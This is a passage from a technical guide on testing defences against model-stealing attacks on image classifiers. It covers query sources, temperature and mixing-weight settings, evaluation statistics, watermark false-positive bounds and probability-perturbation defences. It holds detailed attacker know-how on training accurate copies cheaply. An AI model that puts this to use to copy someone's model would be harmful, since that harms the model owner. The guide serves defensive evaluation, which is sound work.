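Training on top labels instead of probabilities usually makes the copy worse. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a watermark for classifiers, reports copying three source models with public images as queries. For CIFAR-10, the copy had 75.9% accuracy when trained on probabilities and 67.0% when trained on top labels. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 87.2% and 64.6%. But for CIFAR-100, the copy trained on top labels was slightly better, with 34.2% against 31.4%. Neither attack worked very well there, since the source model had 50.7% accuracy.

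### Where the labels come from

For the label term, an attacker may own true labels, may use the source model's top choices, or may do without labels altogether.

True labels add to what the copy can learn from the source model's answers only when the source model is wrong, because otherwise its top choice is already the true label. Zhu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.0% test accuracy and a CIFAR-100 classifier with 77.3%. On images like those in the test sets, true labels would correct the first model on about 5% of inputs and the second on about 23%. The benefit is usually smaller if the attacker queries with the source model's own training images, because a large network tends to classify nearly all of them correctly.

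Every answer includes the source model's top choice, which the attacker can use as a training label. If the attacker also has unaltered probabilities, adding this label only makes the training target sharper. When the source model is wrong, the label reinforces its mistake, which suits an attacker who wants fidelity. Top choices are more useful when the probabilities have been rounded, truncated or deliberately altered, because the top choice often stays the same when the other probabilities are changed or removed.

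Zhu and colleagues note that extraction attackers typically set the label term's weight to zero to save the cost of labelling. Yang and colleagues do the same in the DeepTracer tests because they assume, like Ullah and Khojasteh, that the attacker has no true labels. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another watermark proposal that shares some authors with DeepTracer, also keeps only the KL term.

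It is realistic to assume that an attacker lacks the true labels, but that doesn't force the attacker to set α = 1, because the source model's top choices are always available to use as labels instead. The assumption is odd in some of these tests, though. The distillation attacker in the DeepTracer paper has the source model's entire training set without its labels, but someone who had obtained the images would often have the labels too.

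The DeepTracer, ComMark and ADS-C papers all include attackers who train on soft targets alone and attackers who train on top choices alone. They don't directly cover the mixed loss, and its result need not lie between the other two. Hinton and colleagues found that a mixture worked better than soft targets alone when the labels were correct. When a defence has altered the probabilities, the two loss terms train the copy towards different outputs, and only a test can show which term has more effect.

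### Where the inputs come from

The best queries are usually inputs like those the source model was trained on. Atli and colleagues found that access to such data made the attack more effective. It also let the attacker evade a filter they had built to recognise an attacker's queries by how much they differed from normal ones. But collecting thousands of suitable images is already much of the work of building a model, so the source model saves the attacker only the labelling. In fields with private data, such as medicine, the images may be impossible to get.

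An attacker can use public images in place of the original training images. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the source model's design, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker can train a copy without knowing what the classes mean because the KL term only compares the two models' outputs position by position. The researchers found that random images from an unrelated collection were enough to produce a good copy, and they estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

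Atli and colleagues repeated the attack against five image classifiers. They used 100,000 images from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and received full probabilities.

| Source model's task | Source model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
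| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |

The copy of the retina model was the weakest, perhaps because everyday photographs have little in common with retina scans. The other results are strong, but the conditions favoured the attacker because the source models and the copies had the same architecture and both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

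Not every public collection works as well. In both watermark papers, the researchers queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with several sets of images and measured the copy's accuracy:

| Query images | Yang and colleagues, DeepTracer | Yang and colleagues, ComMark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (same distribution) | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 81.4% | 39.1% (copy with a different architecture) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 72.3% |
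| NICO, a set of photographs | 75.8% | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST | 31.9% | not tested |
| Faces | not tested | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs | not tested | 22.9% |
| *Source model's own accuracy* | *85.7%* | *88.1%* |

The variety of the queries seems to matter at least as much as their resemblance to the target task's data. General photographs worked well as queries to the traffic-sign classifier, but traffic signs worked poorly on a classifier of animals and vehicles. Atli and colleagues found that less diverse queries weakened the attack. Careful selection within a varied collection may add little. When Zhu and colleagues used a language model to favour ImageNet classes with names close to those of the target task, accuracy was only 0.37 percentage points higher than with a random choice.

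An attacker without enough suitable images can create them. One approach makes small changes to a few real training images. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, notes that this method was meant to trace the source model's decision boundaries to make adversarial examples, and that its copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks. The other approach trains a generator from scratch, as Truong and colleagues did. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two such attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

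Zhu and colleagues report similar figures. Truong and colleagues' attack used 20 million queries, while attacks with real images used 50,000 when the images came from the source model's distribution and 100,000 when they were public. At an illustrative $1 per thousand queries, these attacks would cost $20,000, $50 and $100 respectively. Newer generators can need far fewer queries, and one in the same comparison used 250,000 on CIFAR-10.

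Results for generated inputs also vary widely between laboratories. Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on a different source model and got about 41%, and Yang and colleagues got about 26% in the DeepTracer tests. If such an attack produces a poor copy of a defended model, the attack itself may have failed to train. The tester can check this by running it on the undefended model first.

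The choice of inputs limits the choice of labels, because generated images and most public ones have no true label among the source model's classes. Some public images do have one, since 42% of the Caltech classes in Atli and colleagues' experiments also appear in ImageNet. Attackers with true labels therefore usually have data from the source model's own field, as a competitor or a former customer might. They can use the full mixed loss and need the fewest queries.

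## Choosing the temperature and the mixing weight

An attacker can try many settings of T and α on the stored answers without sending another query. A tester who fixes one setting in advance may therefore be testing against a weaker attacker than the owner will face.

### Why a temperature of 1 can waste the soft output

The classifiers that Ullah and Khojasteh tested were so confident that their soft outputs at T = 1 were nearly hard labels. Copies trained on these outputs were about as accurate as copies trained on hard labels. On CIFAR-10, copies reached 81.4% accuracy with the probabilities and 81.6% with only the top choices. On CIFAR-100, they reached 47.3% and 47.0%.

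The temperature an attacker needs depends on how far the top logit is ahead of the runner-up. If the lead is g, the runner-up's softened probability is exp(−g/T) times that of the top class. Ullah and Khojasteh report the median lead for three source models, which gives these ratios:

| Source model | Median lead | Ratio at T = 1 | Ratio at T = 4 | Ratio at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 0.00006% | 2.7% | 49% |
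| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.3 | 0.02% | 13% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | 76% |

A temperature of 4 reveals a good deal about the CIFAR-100 model but much less about the CIFAR-10 model. The number of classes is a poor predictor of how much a given temperature will reveal. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its source model was more confident, which Ullah and Khojasteh attribute to pretraining on ImageNet. They add that commercial services tend to deploy strong pretrained models, so an owner should expect the top class to have a large lead over the others, and measure it.

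Leads also vary widely within one model. For CIFAR-10, a tenth of inputs had a lead below 3.9 and another tenth had one above 21. At T = 4, a lead of 3.9 gives a ratio of 38% and a lead of 21 gives 0.5%, so no single temperature suits every answer.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) likewise found that which temperatures work depends on the source model's confidence on the training images. A 56-layer network classified nearly all of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly and with high confidence, and T = 4 worked well. A 20-layer network couldn't fit those images perfectly, so lower temperatures also worked, though T = 4 was still the best. An attacker who queries with the source model's own training images will probably need a higher temperature than one who uses new images.

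### How much high temperatures gained in an extraction attack

Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 100 when the queries came from the source model's distribution and 1,000 when they were public images, both much higher than in most distillation papers. They softened both models' outputs and used no label term. In the first setting, they compared their attack with Knockoff Nets, an earlier attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, with 50,000 queries for each.

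| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Knockoff Nets | 91.6% | about 71% |
| Zhu and colleagues, full-resolution training only | 94.1% | 76.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, complete recipe | 95.5% | 78.4% |

The complete recipe produced copies slightly more accurate than their source models, but not all of the gain came from temperature. The recipe also trains the copy mostly on random crops shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, switching to the full 32 × 32 images only in the final epochs. This saves computation and keeps the copy from fitting the stored answers too quickly. Without this change, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100.

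That leaves about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 5 on CIFAR-100. Temperature is the only other change that Zhu and colleagues describe for this setting, and the rest of the training setup was probably the same, since training took almost exactly as long as for Knockoff Nets. If a defence is tested only at T = 1, several points of its apparent protection could therefore come from the tester's choice of temperature.

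With 100,000 public images and T = 1,000, the copies reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on CIFAR-100. The strongest rival attack, which selects its queries in stages, reached 90.7% and 69.5% with the same number of queries. In this setting alone, the first attack also selected ImageNet classes by name and adjusted the copy's last layer to the inputs it received after training. Neither change explains much of the gap on CIFAR-10; the adjustment added only 0.02 points. The low-resolution stage lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.6 points in this setting, so it doesn't always help.

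On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy rose with temperature up to about T = 10 and then levelled off. The copy also improved faster during training at T = 100 than at T = 1. The levelling-off is consistent with the high-temperature limit, where distillation becomes logit matching and the KL term no longer depends on T, provided the loss includes the factor of T².

If the service rounds its answers, the best temperature may be much lower, because softening magnifies the rounding errors.

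### When the service softens the answers

Ullah and Khojasteh also tested what happens when the service softens its outputs, with no other defence in place. The service divided its logits by a temperature before returning probabilities, and the copy was trained to match these at a temperature of 1. With the service at T = 4, the copy's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, but fell by 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The drop on CIFAR-10 was larger at higher temperatures, reaching 6.5 points at T = 12.

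They conclude that softening helps an attacker only if the source model has useful dark knowledge to reveal. Their evidence comes from two settings with the same median top probability, 0.42. The CIFAR-100 copy gained 4.7 points at T = 4, while the CIFAR-10 copy lost 5.2 at T = 10. The CIFAR-10 loss seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 copies improved at high temperatures.

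The two experiments trained the copy towards different logits. When both sides are softened, the copy learns to match the source model's logits. When only the service's side is softened, it learns to match those logits divided by T. In the worked example, the source model's logits were (5, 2, 0) and the copy's were (3, 2, 1). At T = 4 the gradients are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
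| Both sides softened | −0.597 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
| Only the service's side softened | 0.097 | −0.024 | −0.073 |

If the temperature softens both the target and the copy, training raises the copy's logit for class 1, because its lead over the other classes is too small. If the temperature softens only the target, training lowers that logit, because the target logits become (1.25, 0.5, 0) and the copy's lead is then too large.

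A copy that fit the smaller logits perfectly would still make the same top choices, but copies are imperfect, and an error of a given size is more likely to change the top choice when the leads are small. At T = 12, the median CIFAR-10 lead shrinks from 14.4 to 1.2. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but Ullah and Khojasteh also used a smaller network for the copy and trained it for 50 epochs without varying the images.

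*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) derives the softmax from a principle of maximum entropy and shows that the two models' temperatures can differ, so softening only one side isn't a mistake in itself. But the attacker can choose to reverse the service's softening and then soften both sides. The losses on CIFAR-10 are therefore no evidence that a softened service is safer.

The gain on CIFAR-100 suggests that the paper's main experiments understate the attack on an undefended model. An attacker who gets ordinary probabilities can soften them to T = 4 and train on exactly the same targets that produced the gain. The undefended copy in the main experiments reached 47.3%, but the same attacker could have reached about 52% with the same queries.

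### When a lower temperature works better

High temperatures help only if the source model's lower-ranked logits are worth copying. Kim and colleagues trained copies on CIFAR-100 with the KL term alone. In one test, they stopped training the source model after ten epochs, when it classified only 53.8% of its training images correctly.

| Copy's accuracy | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 | High-temperature limit |
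|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small copy | 72.9% | 74.9% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| Copy the same size as the source model | 78.0% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Small copy of the half-trained source model | 51.4% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

With the half-trained source model, T = 0.5 was best, at 52.1%. Low temperatures also worked best when the source model had learned from many wrong labels. A perturbation defence could also favour low temperatures, because it makes the lower-ranked probabilities unreliable and a high temperature gives them more weight. The best temperature for the undefended model may then work poorly on the defended one, so a tester has to sweep the temperature separately for each.

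The best temperature may also depend on whether the attacker wants accuracy or fidelity. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and found that higher ones raised test accuracy most when the copy had little data, but lowered the copy's agreement with the source model on the training images. They warn that they hadn't optimised the training settings in this experiment, so it is safer to measure fidelity at each temperature than to assume this pattern holds.

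Results from image models don't carry over directly to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on copies with 198 million to 1.8 billion parameters. T = 1 was best at every size, and temperatures above 3 hurt performance. In Luong and Chen's GPT-2 experiments, by contrast, tuning the temperature helped ordinary KL a lot. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the best temperature varied with the copy's size and the difficulty of the task.

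### What is known about the mixing weight

Most evidence on α comes from research on compressing models, since extraction papers usually drop the label term. In one exception, *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker trains the copy first on true labels and then on softened outputs, so there is no mixing weight to compare.

In the compression literature, common practice and the evidence disagree. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, list T between 3 and 5 and a weight of 0.9 on the label term as popular choices. In the notation used here, that is α = 0.1. But when Kim and colleagues varied both settings on CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose with α. Their paper gives these figures for three copies, with T = 5 wherever the KL term is used:

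| Copy | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 72.7% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Deeper | 75.1% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Wider | 77.3% | 78.3% | 78.7% |

The figures for α = 0.1 appear to come from an earlier paper's runs, so the smaller differences mean little. But for the smallest copy, an attacker using the popular setting would miss more than half of the gain from the soft outputs. The choice of α matters much less at T = 1, where α = 0 and α = 1 gave results within 0.9 points of each other for all five sizes of copy in the same experiments. This is expected if the source model's outputs on its training images are nearly hard labels.

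α may not need fine tuning once it is above 0.5. In the language-model tests in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, results barely changed above that value, and lower values helped only when the source model was particularly weak. The label term was more useful when the source model's answers were incomplete. Keeping only the 128 most likely of about 32,000 tokens raised the copy's loss by 0.11. Setting α = 0.7, with the real next token as the label, brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the result with full answers. A test of a service that truncates its answers should therefore include a mixed loss, even if α = 1 is best with full answers.

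### When true labels correct the source model

When the source model is wrong and the attacker has the true label, the mixing weight α determines whether the copy ranks the true class or the source model's choice higher.

The gradients give the exact point where this changes. Take a copy with equal logits for the source model's wrong choice and the true class. Let d be the source model's softened probability for its wrong choice minus its softened probability for the true class. The KL term pushes the wrong choice up relative to the true class by T · d, and the label term pushes it down by 1. With their weights, the pushes balance when α · T · d = 1 − α. A copy flexible enough to fit this input will rank the true class higher if:

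α < 1 / (1 + T · d)

Suppose class 2 is the true class in the worked example, where the source model gives class 1 the higher probability. At T = 1, d is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.53. At T = 4, d is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.45. When the source model gives the two classes similar probabilities, d is small and even a slight weight on the labels corrects the mistake.

At high temperatures, T · d approaches the difference between the two logits divided by the number of classes, so the threshold for α rises with the number of classes. For a difference of 3, the threshold is 0.50 with three classes and 0.97 with 100. With many classes, the true labels therefore outweigh many of the source model's mistakes even at α = 0.9 and a very high temperature, and the copy may follow the source model less closely than the attacker expects.

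Whether this helps accuracy depends on how good the source model is and how much labelled data the attacker has. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this with source models made of a pretrained network and a newly trained last layer. With 1,020 flower images, distillation gave 41.4% accuracy and true labels alone gave 35.8%. With 75,750 food images, distillation gave 75.1% and true labels alone gave 81.8%. The food source model had 70.8% accuracy, so an attacker with that many labels had little reason to copy it.

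A copy loses fidelity when it corrects the source model's mistakes. If a copy of Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model got every test image right, its fidelity would be only 77.3%, the source model's own accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that training on both true labels and the source model's outputs tended to lower fidelity, so they left the label term out of their main experiments.

### A small grid to test

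These results support a grid of three temperatures and four mixing weights:

| Mixing weight | Temperatures | Labels | Attacker represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1, 4, 20 | None | Uses only the probabilities |
| α = 0.9 | 1, 4, 20 | Top choices, and true labels if available | Relies mainly on the probabilities |
| α = 0.5 | 1, 4, 20 | Top choices, and true labels if available | Gives both terms equal weight |
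| α = 0 | No effect | Top choices, and true labels if available | Ignores the probabilities |

With top choices as labels, this takes ten training runs, and true labels add seven more. All the runs can use the same stored answers. If T = 20 is best, the tester should also try T = 100, and if T = 1 is best, the tester should try T = 0.5. The tester should record both accuracy and fidelity, since different settings may be best for each. Differences of less than a point may be noise unless they hold over several runs. In Ullah and Khojasteh's undefended tests, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 points across runs that differed only in random seed.

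Some results on the undefended model suggest a problem with the settings or the code:

- If α = 1 is no better than α = 0 with top choices at any temperature, the copy isn't learning from the lower-ranked classes. The service may be rounding them away, or the grid may stop at too low a temperature.
- If the mixed losses at T = 20 give almost the same results as α = 0, the code may lack the factor of T².
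- If training barely progresses at T = 20 and α = 1, the same factor may be missing, or the learning rate may be too low.
- If the loss soon falls almost to zero but test accuracy stays low, the copy is probably memorising the stored answers. Random crops may help more than another temperature.

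## Running the test and reading the result

A test of a defence compares copies of a model made with the defence off to copies of the same model made with it on. The effect of the defence is the difference between the best copies an attacker can train with and without it, so the tester needs to put equal effort into training a good copy in both cases.

### The procedure

1. Write down the attacker's query budget, inputs and view of the service before training anything.
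2. Send the same inputs to the model with the defence off and on, and store both sets of answers.
3. Train copies on each set with the same network design, starting weights, order of examples and training time. Run the whole grid of temperatures and mixing weights on both sets.
4. Pick the best setting for each set on held-out inputs, and repeat it with at least five random seeds.
5. Measure the results on test inputs that played no part in training or in the choice of settings.

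Choosing settings by their test scores would favour lucky runs. An attacker without true labels has to compare settings using the source model's outputs on the held-out inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those outputs towards the query budget and checking whether the attacker's inputs overlap with the source model's training or test data.

If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, roughly what Ullah and Khojasteh found, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a difference below about 0.7 points is inconclusive.

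It helps to pair the runs by giving each copy and its comparison model the same starting weights and order of examples. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) did this with ten pairs per setting, training over 4,000 models in total to measure how much a copy takes from its source. It applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they lean in the predicted direction. If all n pairs favour the prediction, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three pairs, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. Three pairs therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

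The source model's seed can also affect the result. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three source models on photographs of house numbers, differing only in their seeds. Copies of one were measurably closer to it than the comparison models were at most settings, while copies of another showed almost no such effect. If a defence involves retraining the source model, the test should include several retrained versions.

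### Comparison models

A copy's score can have several explanations, and each of these models helps to rule one out:

| Comparison model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Copy trained with the KL term only | The labels did all the work |
| Label-only copy | The probabilities did all the work |
| Model trained on the attacker's true labels, with no queries | The accuracy came from the attacker's own data |
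| Copy of a different source model | The two models agree only because both are accurate |
| Copy trained with equal probabilities for all classes in place of the source model's | Softer targets helped, whatever they contained |
| Independently trained models | The watermark or fingerprint test also flags innocent models |

A copy's high fidelity can look like the result of the attack even when a model trained without queries does almost as well. When Jagielski and colleagues copied the classifier trained on Instagram images, the copy's top-five accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than that of the same network trained on public labels. Fidelity was 86.4% for the copy and 85.0% for the other network. When the attacker used all 1.3 million public images, these figures rose to 96.2% and 95.1%, so an attacker could have reached 95% fidelity without sending any queries.

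They also tested a service that returned only its five highest probabilities out of 1,000. With the smaller set of images, the copy's accuracy was 85.0%, slightly higher than with full answers. Truncation to five classes therefore removed none of the attacker's gain.

The equal-probability control is useful when the attacker has true labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues tried it on Tiny-ImageNet, with a source model trained on heavily varied images. Independent models averaged 64.0% accuracy, distilled copies 64.4%, and the control 65.7%, so the copies' small gain is not evidence that they learned anything from the source model. But these copies were trained on the source model's whole training set, with true labels and a temperature of 1, so the soft outputs could add less than they would for an attacker with little data.

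### Accuracy, fidelity and shared mistakes

A tester should report the copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the source model's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure that all of them reported.

The accuracies of two models limit how high or low their fidelity can be. Two models with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, and can agree on at most 1 − |a − b|. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. It would be wrong to call the second model a better copy of the third than the first is, since neither learned from the third.

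Agreement on the source model's mistakes is harder to explain by accuracy alone. It is the share of the source model's wrong answers that the copy repeats exactly. If the source model's accuracy is a, then:

fidelity = a · (agreement when the source model is right) + (1 − a) · (agreement when it is wrong)

Suppose a source model has 90% accuracy. An independent model agrees with 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives a fidelity of 88.5%. A copy agrees with 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives a fidelity of 90.5%. The 20-point difference on wrong answers is strong evidence of copying, but it changes fidelity by only two points.

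Independent models make some of the same mistakes, because some inputs are hard for all of them, so the measured agreement needs a baseline. Mason-Williams and colleagues subtracted the agreement of their best comparison model. For a small language model that predicts the next character, distillation raised agreement on mistakes by up to 10 points and agreement on correct answers by just over 2. They conclude that distillation passes on errors disproportionately. Part of the imbalance may be arithmetic, though, because if the comparison model already agrees on 95% of correct answers, distillation can add at most five points.

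Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images but only 67% on adversarial examples. A defender worried about adversarial examples should measure fidelity on them too.

The last measurement is how much the defence harms honest users. Zhao and colleagues describe the balance between protection and performance as particularly difficult in high-stakes applications. Accuracy measures only part of this harm. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a doctor. A defence that keeps every top choice but changes its probability would leave accuracy unchanged but send the doctor the wrong scans. The tester should also record how often the top choice changes, how far the probabilities move, and whether answers given with 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time.

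### Why undefended copies disagree with their source

Even without a defence, a copy usually falls well short of perfect fidelity. Stanton and colleagues mainly tested copies with the same design as the source model, which could in principle match it exactly. A copy of a small digit classifier, trained with hundreds of thousands of extra images, agreed with its source on more than 99% of test images. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added computer-generated images to the training set.

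The experiments ruled out several explanations for the gap. Doubling the depth of the copy added only two or three points, and the gap was similar with another network design, larger photographs and film reviews. More varied training images helped slightly. When copying a group of five networks, the best method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature of 4.

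The training process was the main cause of the mismatch. A 20-layer copy matched its source model on only 79% of the images it was trained on after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The source model's weights would have given a perfect match, but training found such a solution only when the copy started near them. Starting from a mix of 37.5% source weights and the rest random led to almost complete agreement, but starting with 25% source weights did not.

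Copies distilled from a different source model often agreed with the first source model nearly as well as its own copies did. A fidelity of 80% on CIFAR-100 may therefore be weak evidence of copying, and a tester needs to measure the fidelity of unrelated copies before interpreting a drop in fidelity as protection.

Stanton and colleagues found that higher fidelity didn't always mean higher accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues later compared distilled copies with models trained on labels across many dataset sizes, and found that gains in fidelity and accuracy were strongly correlated, although fidelity never reached 100%. So when the attacker has little data, a defence that lowers either fidelity or accuracy will probably lower the other too.

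*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, 2025) found that more accurate source models can be copied with higher fidelity. A defence that makes the source model less accurate could therefore reduce fidelity without interfering with the copying itself.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has 92% accuracy, and its owner is testing a defence that alters the probabilities but never the top choice. The attacker can send 20,000 images to the classifier and has true labels for 4,000 other images. The mixed copy uses α = 0.5, with the source model's top choices as labels. Each figure is the average of five seeds at the best temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

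| Model | Accuracy, defence off | Accuracy, defence on | Fidelity, defence off | Fidelity, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL term only | 86.0% | 58.3% | 88.1% | 59.6% |
| KL and label terms | 86.1% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Label-only | 84.0% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| True labels, no queries | 78.2% | 78.2% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

The best undefended copy has 86.1% accuracy and the best defended one has 85.9%. The 0.2-point difference is within the noise, so the test shows no protection against an attacker who adds the label term, which requires no further queries. A test that used only the KL loss would show a 27.7-point drop in accuracy, and the owner might deploy the defence because of it.

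The KL-only result should have raised suspicion by itself, because no sensible attacker would settle for a copy that scores 58.3% when they could build a far better model from 4,000 labelled images.

The label-only row also shows that the attacker would get 84.0% if the service returned only its top choice, so dropping the probabilities would protect this model better than altering them. But honest users would lose the probabilities altogether, and the owner would have to decide whether two points of protection were worth that.

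### When no innocent model fails the test

For a watermark or fingerprint, the owner also needs to know how often the test would flag a model that wasn't copied. The usual check is to run the test on clean models, which are trained independently of the source model. Even if the test flags none of them, the false-positive rate could still be well above zero.

Suppose the test flags a clean model with probability p. The chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

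p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten clean models, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 26%. A test that wrongly flagged one in four innocent developers would still pass this check 5.6% of the time.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the test flags none of n clean models, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is close to 3/n for large n. If it flags one of ten, the bound is 39%. Likewise, a test that flags all ten of ten copies has a detection rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

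The bound assumes that the clean models are independent draws from the kind of models the owner might accuse. Ten networks that differ only in their seeds are weak evidence of how the test would treat models with other designs or training data. The owner also has to fix the threshold for an accusation beforehand, because a threshold chosen so that none of the ten models is accused will give that result whatever the true false-positive rate is. The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspects. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an owner who tests 50 innocent models has a 39% chance of accusing at least one.

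### Common faults and their symptoms

An undertrained copy makes a defence look stronger than it is, especially if altered answers take longer to learn. A copy is undertrained if its agreement with its training answers is still rising when training stops. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, trained copies for far longer than usual and saw test accuracy keep improving. They also got much worse copies with the Adam optimiser than with plain stochastic gradient descent, and Stanton and colleagues found that switching to Adam lowered fidelity. To check for undertraining, the tester can double the training time for both copies. If the gap between them shrinks, the defence was mainly slowing the attacker's training.

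A defence that appears to work at one temperature may fail at another. The effect of temperature also depends on how the loss is coded. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that higher temperatures made copies less similar to their source models, but the loss in their paper has no factor of T². Raising the temperature therefore also shifted weight from the source model's answers to the true labels, which could account for some of the effect. A tester who sees the same pattern should check whether it also appears at α = 1, where there is no label term.

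Starting weights shared by the source model and the copy can bias a test's result in either direction. Many image classifiers start from public weights trained on ImageNet, and an attacker may use the same ones. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 queries to copy a Caltech object classifier whose accuracy was 78.4%. The copy reached 78.1% when it started from public ImageNet weights and 20.1% when it started from random ones. They attribute much of this gap to prior knowledge shared with the source model, but they didn't try weights trained on other data, so they couldn't separate the effect of sharing from the general benefit of pretraining. Sharing random weights seems to matter much less. In tests by Stanton and colleagues, copies agreed with the source model on 77.1% of images when they started from its initial weights and on 77.2% when they didn't.

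The main risk with watermarks and fingerprints is a false accusation of copying. In one Tiny-ImageNet experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, independent models with the same design, starting weights and training data as the source model agreed with it on about 85% of test images, even though their accuracy was only 60.5%. A smaller network of another design, trained on the same labels, agreed on about 50%. Starting weights may be only part of the reason, but the clean models in a test should include some that start from the same public weights as the source model. If the test flags these models as copies but not the other clean models, it is probably detecting a common origin rather than copying.

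The most serious fault in a test is that the attacker never adapts to the defence. Oliynyk and colleagues note that research on adversarial examples routinely tests defences against adaptive attackers, but that general guidelines for testing defences against model stealing don't yet exist. One sign that the attacker hasn't adapted is that a defended copy does worse than a label-only copy, as in the invented example. Another is that every copy in the test uses the loss the defence was designed to disrupt.

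An attacker can also adapt by making better use of the same answers. Jagielski and colleagues sent 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Ordinary training on the answers produced a copy with 53.4% accuracy, while a method that also learned from images they had not sent reached 88.0%. Liang and colleagues found smaller gains from such methods on commercial services, so the tester should measure the benefit on the model being tested. If a defence limits an attacker to a few hundred useful answers, the test should include a copy that also trains on the images the attacker did not send.

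## Defences that alter the returned probabilities

A perturbation defence moves probability onto the wrong classes before the service answers, so that the KL term trains the copy towards those classes. Most of these defences are also designed to keep the source model's top choice, so a customer who only wants to know whether a photograph shows a car still gets the same answer.

### What a preserved top choice leaves exposed

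A defence that leaves the model's top choice unchanged can give only limited protection. An attacker who uses only the top labels gets the same training data whether the defence is on or off, and so ends up with the same copy. The defence can therefore lower the quality of the attacker's best copy only to that of the label-only copy.

An attacker can also use both terms of the loss, with the returned top choice as the label. At a temperature of 1, training on both terms is equivalent to training on a single blended target. If the altered probabilities are p̂ and the top class is t, that target gives t a probability of α · p̂_t + (1 − α) and every other class k a probability of α · p̂_k. Since p̂_t is at least as large as p̂_k, the top class leads in the target by at least 1 − α. With α = 0.5, that lead is at least 50 percentage points, even if the defence brings two classes to a near tie.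 At higher temperatures, finding out what the copy learns requires a test.

An attacker with true labels can lower α until the altered probabilities have little effect on training. The copy then learns less from the source model, and at α = 0 the attacker isn't copying at all. But the attacker never has to accept a copy worse than a model trained on those labels alone.

### Deceptive perturbations

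Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a fixed function, the reverse sigmoid, that lowers high probabilities and raises low ones:

p̂_k = c · (p_k − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(p_k)) − ½))

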